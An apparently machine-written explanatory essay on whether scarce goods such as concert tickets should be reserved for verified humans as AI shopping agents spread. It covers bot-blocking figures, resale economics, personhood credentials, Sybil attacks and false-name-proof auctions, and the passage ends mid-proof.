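# Should scarce goods be reserved for verified humans once AI agents shop for people?

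## Scarce goods, purchase limits and AI agents that shop

Sellers of concert tickets, public appointments and limited releases of shoes or game consoles often charge less than many buyers would pay. Demand then exceeds supply, so sellers limit how many each buyer may take. Resellers have evaded these limits for years with software and false accounts. In 2026 millions of ordinary customers began using AI agents to browse and buy for them. One proposed response to both is to reserve scarce goods for verified humans, meaning people who have shown that they are real and not already in the sale under another name.

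Scarce goods normally go to the buyers willing to pay the most. If 4,000 people want 1,000 tickets, the seller can raise the price until only 1,000 of them still want one. A seller who charges less has to choose among the buyers some other way. The usual rule is first come, first served, and a draw is the common alternative. Buyers can use software to gain an advantage under either rule, by ordering faster than other people in a first-come sale or by submitting many entries in a draw.

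The low price also gives a quick buyer a motive to take every ticket, because each one can be resold at a profit. At the market price, a ticket would resell for about what it cost, so nobody would gain by buying extras to sell. Sellers therefore set a per-person limit, which caps how many units one buyer may take. According to Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, artists control both the price and the limit in concert sales but often lose that control once tickets reach the resale market.

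### A sale of 1,000 tickets

In a hypothetical sale, a venue has 1,000 tickets and limits each person to one. The face price, meaning the price the original seller charges, is 100 dollars, and tickets resell for 250 dollars. Four thousand fans each want one ticket, and one reseller wants as many as possible.

If the venue set no limit and the reseller's program was fast enough, the reseller could buy all 1,000 tickets for 100,000 dollars and sell them for 250,000, a gain of 150,000 dollars before fees. If the venue set a limit and it held, the reseller would get at most one ticket and make 150 dollars. Evading the limit is therefore worth up to 149,850 dollars, so the reseller can afford to spend a lot on getting past the venue's checks.

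The choice of rule affects which fans go and whether they pay 100 dollars or 250. At least 3,000 of the fans will miss the show under any rule, because no check adds seats.

The example uses a fixed resale price for simplicity. In a real sale, the price would probably fall as the reseller listed more tickets, and a reseller who held every ticket might keep some back to raise it again. The example also assumes that at least 1,000 of the 4,000 fans would pay 250 dollars. With the price fixed, the reseller gains 150 dollars on each ticket, so the total gain depends only on how many tickets the reseller gets.

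### What the bot figures count

An abusive bot is software that takes more than its operator's permitted share. It may be a simple script or a capable AI agent. The fullest recent figures on bots at ticket sales come from *Testimony of Daniel M. Wall* (Wall, 2026), which a Live Nation executive vice president gave to a US Senate subcommittee in January. Wall said Ticketmaster blocked about 37 million bots a day in 2022, 227 million a day in 2024 and 566 million a day in the last quarter of 2025. He put the growth since 2022 at more than 3,600 per cent, but his daily figures show an increase of about 15-fold, which is the figure Live Nation used in a later statement.

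Ticketmaster itself counted the attempts its defences blocked, which is very different from counting buyers. The daily figure exceeds the population of the United States, and a single program that tries a page once a second can make 86,400 attempts in a day. The figure also leaves out the bots that got through, which are the ones that take tickets from fans, and Wall gave no estimate of how many genuine customers the filters blocked by mistake. Live Nation also has an interest in a large number, because it is lobbying for tighter resale laws and Ticketmaster is defending a federal lawsuit under the BOTS Act, the US law on ticket bots.

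Account sign-ups are more relevant to the problem of false identities. Wall told the senators that Ticketmaster receives up to 25 million sign-up attempts a day and rejects 99.7 per cent of them. As many as 75,000 a day would still get through. He also said the company had prevented more than a billion fraudulent accounts over two years. At 25 million attempts a day, it would have reached a billion in about 40 days, so the daily figure looks like a peak or a recent level rather than a two-year average. When Ticketmaster asked the owners of suspect existing accounts to verify their identity, well over 90 per cent did not try. Most of those accounts probably belonged to resellers, though some people will abandon an account rather than hand over an identity document.

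Other sellers report smaller numbers. Anderson (2026), in *The bots are stealing the last human part of music*, cites UK government research in which one ticketing platform had blocked more than 40 million bot attempts in a month, about as many as Ticketmaster blocked every day in 2022.

Individual sales show the damage more clearly. Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026) describes an extra matinee that the country singer Garth Brooks put on sale in Kansas City on 23 October. More than 90,000 users joined the queue, most of them bots according to Brooks' team, and the automated traffic held seats across the floor and lower bowl, keeping them from fans. The ticketing company AXS and the venue stopped the sale, and Brooks cancelled the show. The bots did this harm without having to complete a purchase. In London, a presale for the singer RAYE drew 1.8 million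 registrations for a hall of about 5,000 places, or 360 for each place. That total mixes fans with false entries, and registering takes far less effort than buying, so it is a poor measure of either demand or abuse.

### Agents that buy for ordinary customers

While resellers were the main users of buying software, sellers could simply treat any use of it as an offence, but this stopped working in the autumn of 2026.

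Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported from the company's earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by 21 October. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than 200 dollars. These are Meta's figures, and some people who set up an agent may not have let it spend money.

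The payment company Stripe handles the checkout. Muse can pay through Stripe's wallet, Link, at more than a million businesses. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. The customer approves each total in the chat with Muse in Meta's app, but the shop deals with software.

OpenAI's equivalent is a set of agents called Dots, which work inside ChatGPT. They can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for subscribers paying 100 dollars a month and opened them on 2 December to those paying 20 dollars, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots reached Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area at the same time. Forlini gives no user count for Dots to compare with Meta's.

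On 13 November OpenAI added a payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, at first for US subscribers on the more expensive plan. A Dot helps prepare the purchase, then the user reviews the items and total and approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI wants to relax this step later by letting users approve purchases in advance, within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time.

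It is too early to say how widely people will use shopping agents. Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store two weeks after its release, but a retail analyst quoted in CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* declined to call it a tipping point. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. For a ticket seller, though, the question becomes pressing once even a few per cent of the queue uses agents.

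Ticket sellers have so far mostly let AI agents search for tickets but not buy them. Ticketmaster became a partner of Muse within days of its launch, and Schwenger (2026), in *Ticketmaster wird erster Musikpartner für Metas KI-Agenten*, describes an integration that shows users events, seat options and live prices. Anthropic's Claude can also search Ticketmaster's listings, but the fan completes the purchase on Ticketmaster. ChatGPT works the same way, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Ticketmaster launches app within ChatGPT, bringing event discovery to OpenAI’s chatbot*. The next step would be an agent that weighs price, seat and location, fills the basket and pays. Ticketing consultant Chambers (2026) counts such agents among the "good bots" in a survey of the trade, *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)*.

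Amazon took the opposite course and blocked Muse in September. It cited security, privacy and transparency, though Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, places the move in a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon shoppers who try to use Muse on the site get an automatic message about unauthorised access, Kitson (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Steele adds that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November.

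Most of what Amazon sells is not scarce, so a shopper whose agent is blocked can still buy the item by hand. When tickets sell out in minutes, the same block can leave a fan without a seat. A filter against all automation treats a fan's agent trying to buy one ticket the same as a reseller's script trying to buy a thousand.

A principal is the person an agent acts for. An AI delegate is an agent that buys for a principal within that person's authority and the seller's limits. The same model could run a delegate in one sale and an abusive bot in another, so a test that detects AI cannot distinguish a delegate from an abusive bot.

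### Four questions about a buyer

A seller who wants to "keep the bots out" may have any of four questions in mind:

- Is a human present at the purchase?
- Is this human distinct from the other buyers?
- Did this human authorise the purchase?
- Will the buyer use the good or resell it?

Presence is the easiest to confuse with the rest, because the familiar puzzles in which visitors pick out traffic lights test for little besides presence. Wall's list of reseller tools includes browser software for running several sessions at once and services that generate many virtual card numbers. A reseller who clicks through ten accounts by hand, each in its own window, is a human present at ten purchases, but the seller has still dealt with only one person.

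Suppose the venue solves that problem and knows each account belongs to a different human. A fan with one account asks her agent what Saturday's tickets cost, and the agent buys her one for Friday. She is a real person within the purchase limit, but she never agreed to the purchase. For now, the approval step in Muse and ChatGPT Wallet should catch such a mistake. Once users can approve purchases in advance, someone will have to determine whether the Friday ticket fell within the limits she set for her agent.

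A seller who knows that a person authorized a purchase still knows little about where the ticket will end up. Brokers used to pay employees and others to stand in line at the box office, and Wall told the senators that the trade also accepted brokers whose employees each held an account and bought separately. Each buyer was a distinct human who meant to make the purchase, but the tickets went to the broker for resale.

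Using the tickets honestly does not settle the other points either. Suppose a mother opens four accounts under false names to get round a limit of one ticket, then takes her three children to the show. She resells nothing, but she has still taken four people's share of the sale, though many would forgive her more readily than the broker.

Use is also the hardest of the four to check, because the seller has to decide before it happens. Ticketmaster looks for signs afterwards. In three states whose laws forbid limits on transfer, buyers for Billie Eilish's 2025 tour transferred every ticket in 40 per cent of orders. Where she could confine transfers to an exchange that resells at the original price, the rate was 5 per cent. Wall treats a full transfer as a strong sign that the buyer is a broker. But gifts look the same in the data, and restricting transfers lowers the transfer rate whoever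 the buyers are.

### Two meanings of "reserved for verified humans"

"Reserved for verified humans" can describe two different sales. In a humans-only purchase, a person must complete the purchase themselves, without an agent. With a per-person claim, each verified person gets one claim on the good, which they or an agent may use. A claim gives only a chance at a ticket. In the invented sale, 4,000 fans would hold 4,000 claims on 1,000 tickets, and each claim could yield at most one ticket.

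The humans-only rule shuts out a nurse who is on shift when the sale opens, unless she can get to a screen. Under the per-person claim, her agent can take part for her, and she gains nothing by sending five agents because all five draw on the same claim.

For a humans-only sale, the seller must check both presence and distinctness, because without the distinctness check the reseller with ten windows gets ten tickets. For a per-person claim, the seller must check distinctness, plus evidence of authority if an agent makes the claim. Neither rule prevents resale, so a verified fan can still buy a ticket for 100 dollars and sell it for 250. The seller can apply either rule to the whole stock or only to a part of it, called the reserve.

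Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet can be hard to classify as human or agent purchases. A user who approves a Dot's purchase with a fingerprint is certainly present somewhere, and has authorised it about as clearly as anyone could. A strict humans-only rule would still block the sale because an agent helped carry it out.

Much of the available identity technology suits the per-person claim better. A personhood credential is a digital certificate, limited to one per person per issuer, that proves its holder is a real human without revealing which one. Nouran Soliman and Tobin South, who helped write a white paper proposing these credentials, discuss them in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Soliman expected AI agents to act for people, and thought that someone buying online or negotiating a deal might want to be sure the other party had a credential. The credential connects an account to a person but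 can't show who or what is operating the account, since a holder can let software present it. A venue that wants only humans to make purchases also needs to check the buyer at the moment of sale.

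## Why tickets are sold below their resale price, and who gains from resale

A seller could end profitable resale by charging the market price, and economists have long wondered why so many sellers don't. Tickets were underpriced and resold at a profit long before software existed. When Charles Dickens read from *A Christmas Carol* in New York in 1868, the 2-dollar tickets sold out in half a day and reportedly fetched as much as 20 dollars afterwards. *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* (Bhave and Budish, 2017) recounts this episode, along with a report that someone paid a boy 30 dollars in gold for a good place in the queue.

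### Why sellers charge less than they could

Organisers may underprice tickets on purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tickets for Live Entertainment Events* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. They may want to attract fans of all incomes, sell out the venue, sell more merchandise and drinks, or protect the artist's reputation.

The economist Gary Becker observed in 1991 that demand for a concert may drop sharply if it fails to sell out, because people like to go where others go. An organiser who sets the price slightly too high can therefore lose far more than one who sets it slightly too low. Since nobody knows the exact demand before the sale, it is sensible to set the price low.

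Sellers may also keep prices down to protect their long-term reputation. An artist may tour for thirty years, and a fan who feels cheated at one show can stay away from the rest. Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, mentions this bond between artists and fans in the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023). The football federation FIFA drew criticism for its 2026 World Cup ticket prices, and the Congressional Research Service notes that fear of such criticism can lead sellers to charge less than they know buyers would pay.

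These reasons explain why an artist would sell cheap tickets to fans, but not why an artist would want brokers to have them. Bhave and Budish regard the combination of low prices and profitable resale as the real puzzle.

Some tickets may be underpriced because organisers set too few price levels, rather than out of generosity. *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2010) studied 56 large rock concerts from the summer of 2004, most of which had only two price levels for the whole venue. A seat near the stage could cost the same as a far worse one, and the best seats were roughly four times as likely to appear for resale as low- and middle-quality ones. When Leslie and Sorensen simulated charging the resale price for the best tenth of seats, revenue rose by 13 per cent, or about 150,000 dollars per concert. An organiser could earn this without raising the price of the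 cheap seats.

### How the margin pays for speed

Economists call it rent-seeking when people spend time or money to capture an existing gain rather than create anything new. In the invented sale of 1,000 tickets, the gap between the original price of 100 dollars and the resale price of 250 dollars is worth 150,000 dollars. Suppose ten equally fast resellers compete for it. Each can expect about 15,000 dollars, and so can spend up to that much on software, accounts and card numbers without making a loss. If they all do, they use up the whole 150,000 dollars, and the venue still has 1,000 seats. If the venue had charged 250 dollars itself, the audience would have paid the same total, but the venue would have received the extra 150,000 dollars.

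Fans race too. Someone who would otherwise pay 250 dollars saves 150 by getting in first, which may be worth a morning off work.

Ordinary people do the same for other goods. Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory* cites a January 2025 survey about places at popular schools, in which 27 per cent of respondents admitted trying to manipulate the system. Of those, 30 per cent had registered a child at a relative's or friend's address, and 9 per cent had temporarily rented a second home in the catchment area, spending money without adding any school places.

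Software has made it cheaper for professional resellers to buy tickets before the public does, which once required people in a queue in the right city. Bhave and Budish describe how bots later bought the tickets while low-paid workers abroad solved the puzzles meant to stop bots. Even in 2004, Leslie and Sorensen estimate, arriving early typically cost a broker about a sixth of what it cost an ordinary buyer.

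### What resale adds and what the race costs

Resale also does some good. It can move a ticket from someone who would quite like to see the show to someone who badly wants to, or from a fan who has fallen ill to someone who can go. To measure both this benefit and the cost of resale, Leslie and Sorensen matched Ticketmaster's records for about a million tickets with resales on eBay and StubHub. About 5 per cent of the tickets were resold there, at an average of 41 per cent above face price. But a quarter of the resold tickets went for less than face price, and ordinary fans made 46 per cent of the sales.

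Sales records can't show who would have attended if nobody could resell, so Leslie and Sorensen built a model. In the model, buyers first decide how much effort to put into arriving early. When their turn comes, they buy or wait for the resale market, and ticket holders then decide whether to sell. Leslie and Sorensen adjusted the model until its resale rate, its resale prices and how quickly tickets first sold resembled those of the real concerts. Then they ran it again without resale.

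The published version of *Resale and Rent-Seeking* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2014) estimates that resale made the allocation of tickets 5 per cent more efficient on average, meaning that tickets went to people who would pay more to attend. Extra effort in the first sale and the costs of trading offset a third of that gain, leaving a little over 3 per cent. The 2010 version estimated a gain of only 1 per cent, about half of which was lost, and found that resale did more harm than good at some concerts. Both versions show a net benefit on average, but the fivefold difference in the estimated gain suggests that the size of the benefit depends heavily on modelling choices.

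In the 2010 version, the people who attended were 1 per cent worse off than they would have been without resale, because they paid more for their better-matched seats. With every cost and obstacle to trading removed from the model, they were 17 per cent worse off. The sellers, many of them fans, gained more than the total benefit of resale.

Effort spent getting in early is not entirely wasted, because the keenest fans in the model try hardest. When Leslie and Sorensen put buyers in random order instead, the allocation without resale was 31.5 per cent less efficient than when buyers competed to be early. Frictionless resale raised the total net benefit by 58 per cent after a random order, compared with 11 per cent after a race. A draw among verified humans would likewise spare them the effort of racing but leave more tickets with people who would rather sell them. The race may be worse at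 getting tickets to the keenest fans today, though, because a bot can be first in the queue even if the person running it doesn't want to see the band.

Resale has grown since those concerts. Leslie and Sorensen assumed that eBay and StubHub carried half of all resales, which would mean that about 10 per cent of tickets were resold in 2004. By 2011 Ticketmaster estimated that buyers resold 20 per cent of the tickets it sold.

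### When Ticketmaster auctioned the best seats

In 2003 Ticketmaster began auctioning some concert seats. Its chief executive said artists were starting to ask why the extra money should go to "Bob the Broker". Bidders named a price per ticket over several days. Higher bidders got better seats, and each winner paid what they had bid.

Budish and Bhave (2023), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, the published version of the 2017 paper, report that the auctions roughly doubled artists' revenue and nearly eliminated the average profit from resale. The data cover every US concert on the 22 tours that used the auctions in 2007, 576 concerts in all. Artists auctioned about 97 seats per concert and sold others of the same grade at a fixed price, so the researchers knew what each auctioned seat would otherwise have cost. For its resale value, they looked up eBay sales for the same concert,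 section and row. The working paper gives these figures:

| | At face price | At auction |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a ticket | 145 dollars | 274 dollars |
| Average profit from resale, after eBay's fees | 136 dollars | 6 dollars |
| Total revenue from the auctioned seats | 8.5 million dollars | 16.9 million dollars |

The first two rows cover the seats with a matching eBay sale, and the 6 dollars is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment is good evidence that resellers' profit comes from the low face price, since the profit vanished when the price rose. It is weaker evidence about the revenue from auctioning a whole arena, because artists always picked good seats for the auctions, and those tend to be the most underpriced.

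Fans pay no less at an auction than they would to a broker. The 129-dollar difference between the two average prices went to the artist, but fans still had to pay 274 dollars on average.

The auctions died out anyway. Bhave and Budish found hardly any after 2011, and none when they checked arena and stadium concerts in five large US cities in July 2017. They suspect that fans like the simplicity of a posted price and find bidding for a seat distasteful. Ticketmaster had also built its own resale business by then. Resale fees were about 20 to 25 per cent of the full resale price, or $50 to $62.50 on a ticket that resells for $250. The company may therefore have earned more from resale than it could have by ending it.

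### The fair price ticketing curse

When an organiser sells tickets below the market price, resellers can profit from the difference. The "curse" in the title of Courty (2019), *Ticket resale, bots, and the fair price ticketing curse*, is the difficulty of selling tickets at prices out of line with demand while keeping resellers from profiting. The organiser can't simply ban all transfers, because some fans need to pass a ticket on.

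Courty, an economist at the University of Victoria, compares three ways to handle resale. A ban might stop brokers, but it leaves some seats empty and frustrates fans whose plans change. The 2012 London Olympics restricted resale and had large blocks of empty seats, many of them allocated to corporate sponsors who did not turn up. An open resale market fills seats but lets brokers profit. With a central exchange, fans return tickets they can't use to the organiser, who reallocates them by lottery among fans who missed out and keeps a ledger of who owns each ticket.

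This proposal is theoretical, and it depends on the ledger. Without it, a broker could sell a ticket privately for 250 dollars, outside the exchange. The draw for returned tickets also needs an identity check, since a broker with fifty accounts would otherwise have fifty chances. Under the proposal in *How to Get Rid of Ticket Bots?*, Courty's plain-language summary, artists could still choose between selling tickets that fans may return at face price and tickets that anyone may resell for profit, as long as they told buyers which kind they were getting.

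### Equal claims or the highest bidder

In judging whether an allocation is efficient, Leslie and Sorensen measure how much people value a seat by what they would pay for it, which is a poor measure when incomes differ. A lawyer who earns 100 dollars an hour might pay 250 dollars for a ticket, while a shop assistant who earns 15 dollars an hour might pay at most 150. An auction would sell the ticket to the lawyer, even though the shop assistant would be offering ten hours' pay and the lawyer only two and a half.

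Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity…*, worked out when this objection is strong enough to justify equal shares. In his model, a person facing price *p* buys

*A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

units of a scarce good, where *A* and *B* are constants. The term *ε* is the person's need compared with the average, and *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to them. It is high for poor people and averages 1. Ideally, everyone would get the average share plus *ε*.

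Equal shares ignore need, so each person's share is wrong by *ε*. At the price that clears the market, need counts in full but so does income, and each person's share is wrong by *Bp*(1 − *λ*). Weitzman squared the errors, averaged them over the population and subtracted one result from the other. With *V* for the variance, a measure of spread, the advantage of prices over equal shares is

*V*(*ε*) − *B*²*p*²*V*(*λ*).

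Prices therefore do better when needs differ widely and incomes are similar. Equal shares do better when needs are similar and incomes differ widely.

Suppose eight units are to be divided among two rich people and two poor people, and in each pair one person needs 3 units and the other needs 1. Equal shares give everyone 2. If *A* is 4, *Bp* is 2, and *λ* is 0.5 for the rich and 1.5 for the poor, the market gives the rich 4 and 2 units and the poor 2 and 0. Both systems leave everyone one unit away from what they need, so they tie. If the difference in *λ* were half as large, the market would be off by only half a unit per person and would do better than equal shares. If the difference in needs were half as large instead, equal shares would be off by half a unit per person and the market by one, so equal shares would do better.

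Weitzman assumed that need and income are unrelated. Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, allowed for a link between them. In his model, a seller wants the goods to reach people with a certain trait but can judge them only by their willingness to pay and a few observable facts. Whether the seller should use prices depends on how well willingness to pay predicts the trait. In the 2009 working version, Condorelli notes that prices may work badly when the people who value the good most tend to be least able to spare the money. Young fans may be an example. Odahara (2026), in *Reversing Reserve Logic*, notes that the deposit they can afford need not reflect how much they want to attend.

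The case for equal claims is weak where these conditions don't hold. If a band's fans all earn about the same, the highest bidders are probably the keenest. Needs can also differ too much for equal treatment to work well. A ticket can't be divided, so people with equal claims get equal chances in a draw. If 1,000 devoted fans and 3,000 mildly curious people enter, about three quarters of the tickets will go to the curious.

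The kind of good also matters. Weitzman had in mind goods such as food, shelter, medical care and legal aid, which many people think should go to those who need them most. Clinic appointments fit that description much better than limited-edition shoes do. Concert tickets are harder to classify, though an artist who wants poorer fans at the show has already chosen to treat them as this kind of good.

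Weitzman's formula also leaves out what happens to the money buyers pay, which he warned might matter more than anything else. A city that auctioned appointments could spend the proceeds on more staff and shorten the wait for everyone, whereas a reseller would keep the profit.

### The case for resale

Wong and Woods (2025) told American radio listeners in *The economic role of reseller bots in the ticket market* that reseller bots have an economic function despite their reputation. Resale lets people who were at work when the sale opened, or who heard about the show late, still go if they pay enough. In Leslie and Sorensen's data, half of all resales took place in the last 26 days before the concert and a quarter in the last week. Someone has to hold the tickets until then and take the risk that demand will be lower than expected. Brokers lost money on about one ticket in five.

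Fans can resell tickets to each other, but less easily than brokers can. Leslie and Sorensen estimated that the trouble and reluctance involved in reselling a ticket were equivalent to a cost of about $61 for an ordinary fan, and less for a broker. In their simulations, adding a few brokers made even the audience better off, because more tickets reached people who wanted them. The audience was worse off only when brokers made up as many as one in ten buyers.

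Resale can also help the poorer fans whom equal claims are supposed to protect. Suppose a student gets a ticket for 100 dollars and could sell it for 250. She may well prefer the 150 dollars to the concert, and a ban on resale takes that choice away from her. Weitzman accepted that, by ordinary economic reasoning, people are better off with ration tickets they can sell than with ones they can't, although the good may then not reach those who need it most.

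Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, a policy paper in favour of banning resale above face price, estimates that such resale costs American audiences 4.9 billion dollars a year, while buyers save 414 million dollars when brokers sell below face price. Part of the 4.9 billion goes to other fans who resold their tickets, so the figure overstates the loss to society as a whole. Shearer also argues that high prices normally encourage more supply, but can't do so when the broker collects the money instead of the artist. This argument is hard to rebut for a single night in a full arena.

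Brokers do much of their good after the first sale, and they could still do it if they had paid the market price. Bhave and Budish found that bidders who had won at least ten of Ticketmaster's auctions, many of them probably professional resellers, made about 19 dollars a ticket, which may be a fair return for their time and risk. Someone who bought the auctioned seats at face price would have made an average of 136 dollars a ticket. Most of what a broker earns on an underpriced ticket therefore seems to be a reward for getting it at face price.

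### Who would get the margin under a reserve

Suppose the venue in the invented sale reserves all 1,000 tickets for verified humans, gives each person one claim and holds a draw. If only the 4,000 fans enter, 1,000 of them each get a ticket worth 250 dollars for 100. The margin of 150,000 dollars goes to those fans instead of the reseller, and the venue still earns 100,000 dollars.

Some of the winners will sell. If 200 of them do, they make a total profit of 30,000 dollars, 200 other fans pay 250 dollars each, and the other 800 winners see the show for 100 dollars each. As more winners sell, the audience becomes more like the one the reseller would have sold to, with more people paying 250 dollars.

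The draw will also attract people who have no interest in the show. With 4,000 entrants, each claim has a one in four chance of a 150-dollar margin, so it is worth 37.50 dollars on average. In Leslie and Sorensen's simulations, easier resale sharply increased the effort that the least interested buyers put into getting tickets, and a draw requires hardly any effort. If 6,000 more people enter only to resell, the 4,000 fans can expect to win just 400 of the tickets. A check for personhood would admit all the resellers, because they are real people with one claim each.

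## False identities and which sales rules withstand them

One reseller could register all 6,000 extra entries in that draw and keep everything they win. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants to get more than one participant's share. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) takes the name from a book about a woman with many personalities.

Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store each other's files. Such a network keeps several copies of a file in case a machine fails or its operator cheats. If an operator passes off one machine as five, all five copies may be on the same disk.

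### What Douceur proved

In Douceur's model, participants know each other only through messages. An honest participant presents one identity, a dishonest one may present many, and each honest participant has to decide which identities to accept. The other assumptions favour the defence, since every message arrives and encryption stops anyone from stealing an existing identity. The only remaining problem is that dishonest participants can create new ones.

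Without a trusted authority, a participant can test newcomers directly. The test has to be something one party can't do many times at once, such as solving a puzzle that takes a computer a fixed amount of work. But an attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 500 puzzles in the same time and pass as 500 participants. A venue that wanted to admit fans with old phones would have to set an easy puzzle, which a reseller with a fast server could solve hundreds of times.

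The defender also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass once, then reuse the same computer to pass again and again under other names. A presale that takes registrations for a week gives a reseller plenty of time to do this.

The alternative is to let accepted participants vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the resources of a single participant can cheat if the honest participants run their tests at different times. With 4,000 honest participants, that attacker could present a different identity to each group of ten and collect enough vouchers for 400 identities.

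Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can tell identities apart only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

A ticket seller is in a better position, because it runs the sale and can refuse any account. But it doesn't know who is behind the accounts, so it still needs someone else to vouch for them. Douceur warns that many systems depend on an outside authority that their designers overlook. One storage network identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for a newer kind of address would have removed much of this protection. A seller who allows one account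 per phone number likewise relies on phone companies, which sell numbers and have no reason to limit each person to one.

### False entries in a ticket draw

Suppose the venue draws 1,000 winners from 4,000 fans and *k* false entries, all belonging to one reseller. Each entry wins with probability 1,000/(4,000 + *k*). The reseller makes 150 dollars on each ticket, so before paying for the identities it can expect to gain

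150,000*k*/(4,000 + *k*) dollars.

A reseller with 6,000 false entries can expect 600 tickets and a gain of 90,000 dollars before the cost of the identities. If each identity costs 15 dollars, the reseller breaks even.

A reseller who had to pay 15 dollars for an identity would do better to buy fewer, though, because each false entry also reduces the chances of the others. One more entry adds about 150,000 × 4,000/(4,000 + *k*)² dollars to the expected gain. That is about 37.50 dollars for the first entry but only 6 dollars for the 6,000th. The reseller should stop when the next entry would add less than it costs:

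| Cost of one identity | Most profitable number of false entries | Expected tickets | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 73,460 | 948 | 134,900 dollars |
| 1 dollar | 20,495 | 837 | 105,000 dollars |
| 15 dollars | 2,325 | 368 | 20,300 dollars |
| 30 dollars | 472 | 106 | 1,700 dollars |
| 37.50 dollars | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 15 dollars an identity, the reseller still makes about 20,000 dollars. Even the first false entry stays profitable until an identity costs about 37.50 dollars. If many small resellers compete, each ignores the harm its entries do to the others, so they keep adding entries until the average one only just covers its cost. At 15 dollars, they would reach 6,000 entries and spend all 90,000 dollars they earn on identities.

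In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) analyse the general case, in which participants share a reward in proportion to the identities they present and pay a fixed cost for each one. They note that economists usually assume, in effect, that a second identity is infinitely expensive, while most researchers who study Sybil attacks assume that only the attacker can create extra identities. In a ticket draw, ordinary fans can also create them. A fan who enters twice nearly doubles her chance of a ticket, but if all 4,000 fans do it, their chances are about the same as before. If identities cost nothing, a fan always gains by adding another entry.

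The venue's own records would not show the attack. If the reseller wins 600 tickets on 600 accounts, the venue sees 1,000 accounts with one ticket each, which looks perfectly equal. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) proves that a better statistic can't solve this, because any measure of inequality that false accounts cannot distort must violate a basic principle, that inequality falls when a richer person gives to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two.

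### For a single good, only an auction passes every test

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a sales rule false-name-proof if each buyer does best by stating their true value under one name, whatever the other buyers do. A draw at a fixed price fails this test because a buyer can gain by entering twice under different names. Yokoo and colleagues point out that such a draw still withstands collusion, in the sense that no group of buyers can gain by misstating what they would pay.

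A second-price auction for a single good withstands false identities. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A false bid below her own can't win and may raise the price she pays. A false bid above her own can't win her the good for less than she would have paid by bidding honestly, and it may make her pay more than the good is worth to her.

Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, asked whether any other rule would work, with ticket resale as one of their motivating cases. In their model, a seller has one good and each bidder submits a single bid. Let *x*(*b*; *w*) be the chance of winning for someone who bids *b* when the others' bids are *w*, and let *p*(*b*; *w*) be that person's expected payment. If the good is worth *v* to the bidder, the expected gain is

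*G*(*b*; *w*) = *v* · *x*(*b*; *w*) − *p*(*b*; *w*).

Pan and colleagues set five conditions, or axioms. In the last row of the table, *u* is the false bid:

| Axiom | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Payment normalisation | A bidder who bids zero pays nothing | *p*(0; *w*) ≤ 0 |
| Non-wastefulness | The good always goes to someone | The values of *x* for all bidders add up to 1 |
| Symmetry | Two bidders who swap bids also swap results | *x* and *p* are the same functions for everyone |
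| Incentive compatibility | No other bid does better than the honest one | *G*(*v*; *w*) ≥ *G*(*b*; *w*) for every *b* |
| Sybil-proofness | Adding a false bidder never helps | *G*(*v*; *w*) ≥ *G*(*v*; *w*, *u*) + *G*(*u*; *w*, *v*) for every *u* |

They prove that only a second-price auction that breaks ties at random satisfies all five. A lottery, or any other rule that sometimes passes over the highest bidder, violates at least one.

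The proof uses a 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson. If a sales rule is incentive compatible, a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning, and an honest bidder's gain equals the area under the curve of *x* from zero to *v*.

1. Suppose the good is worth 100 dollars to Ann and she faces a crowd who all bid 80. She adds a false bidder at 80, which makes *n* bidders at that price. If her own bid now wins with probability *x*, the false one wins with probability (1 − *x*)/*n*. It pays at most 80 dollars when it wins, so it adds at least 20(1 − *x*)/*n* dollars to her gain. To remove the temptation, the rule must already give her that much more when she has one rival fewer. This holds for a crowd of any size, so her gain against a single rival must be at least the sum of all these amounts. But the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, and she can't gain more than 100 dollars.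 Her chance of winning must therefore come arbitrarily close to certainty in some large crowds.

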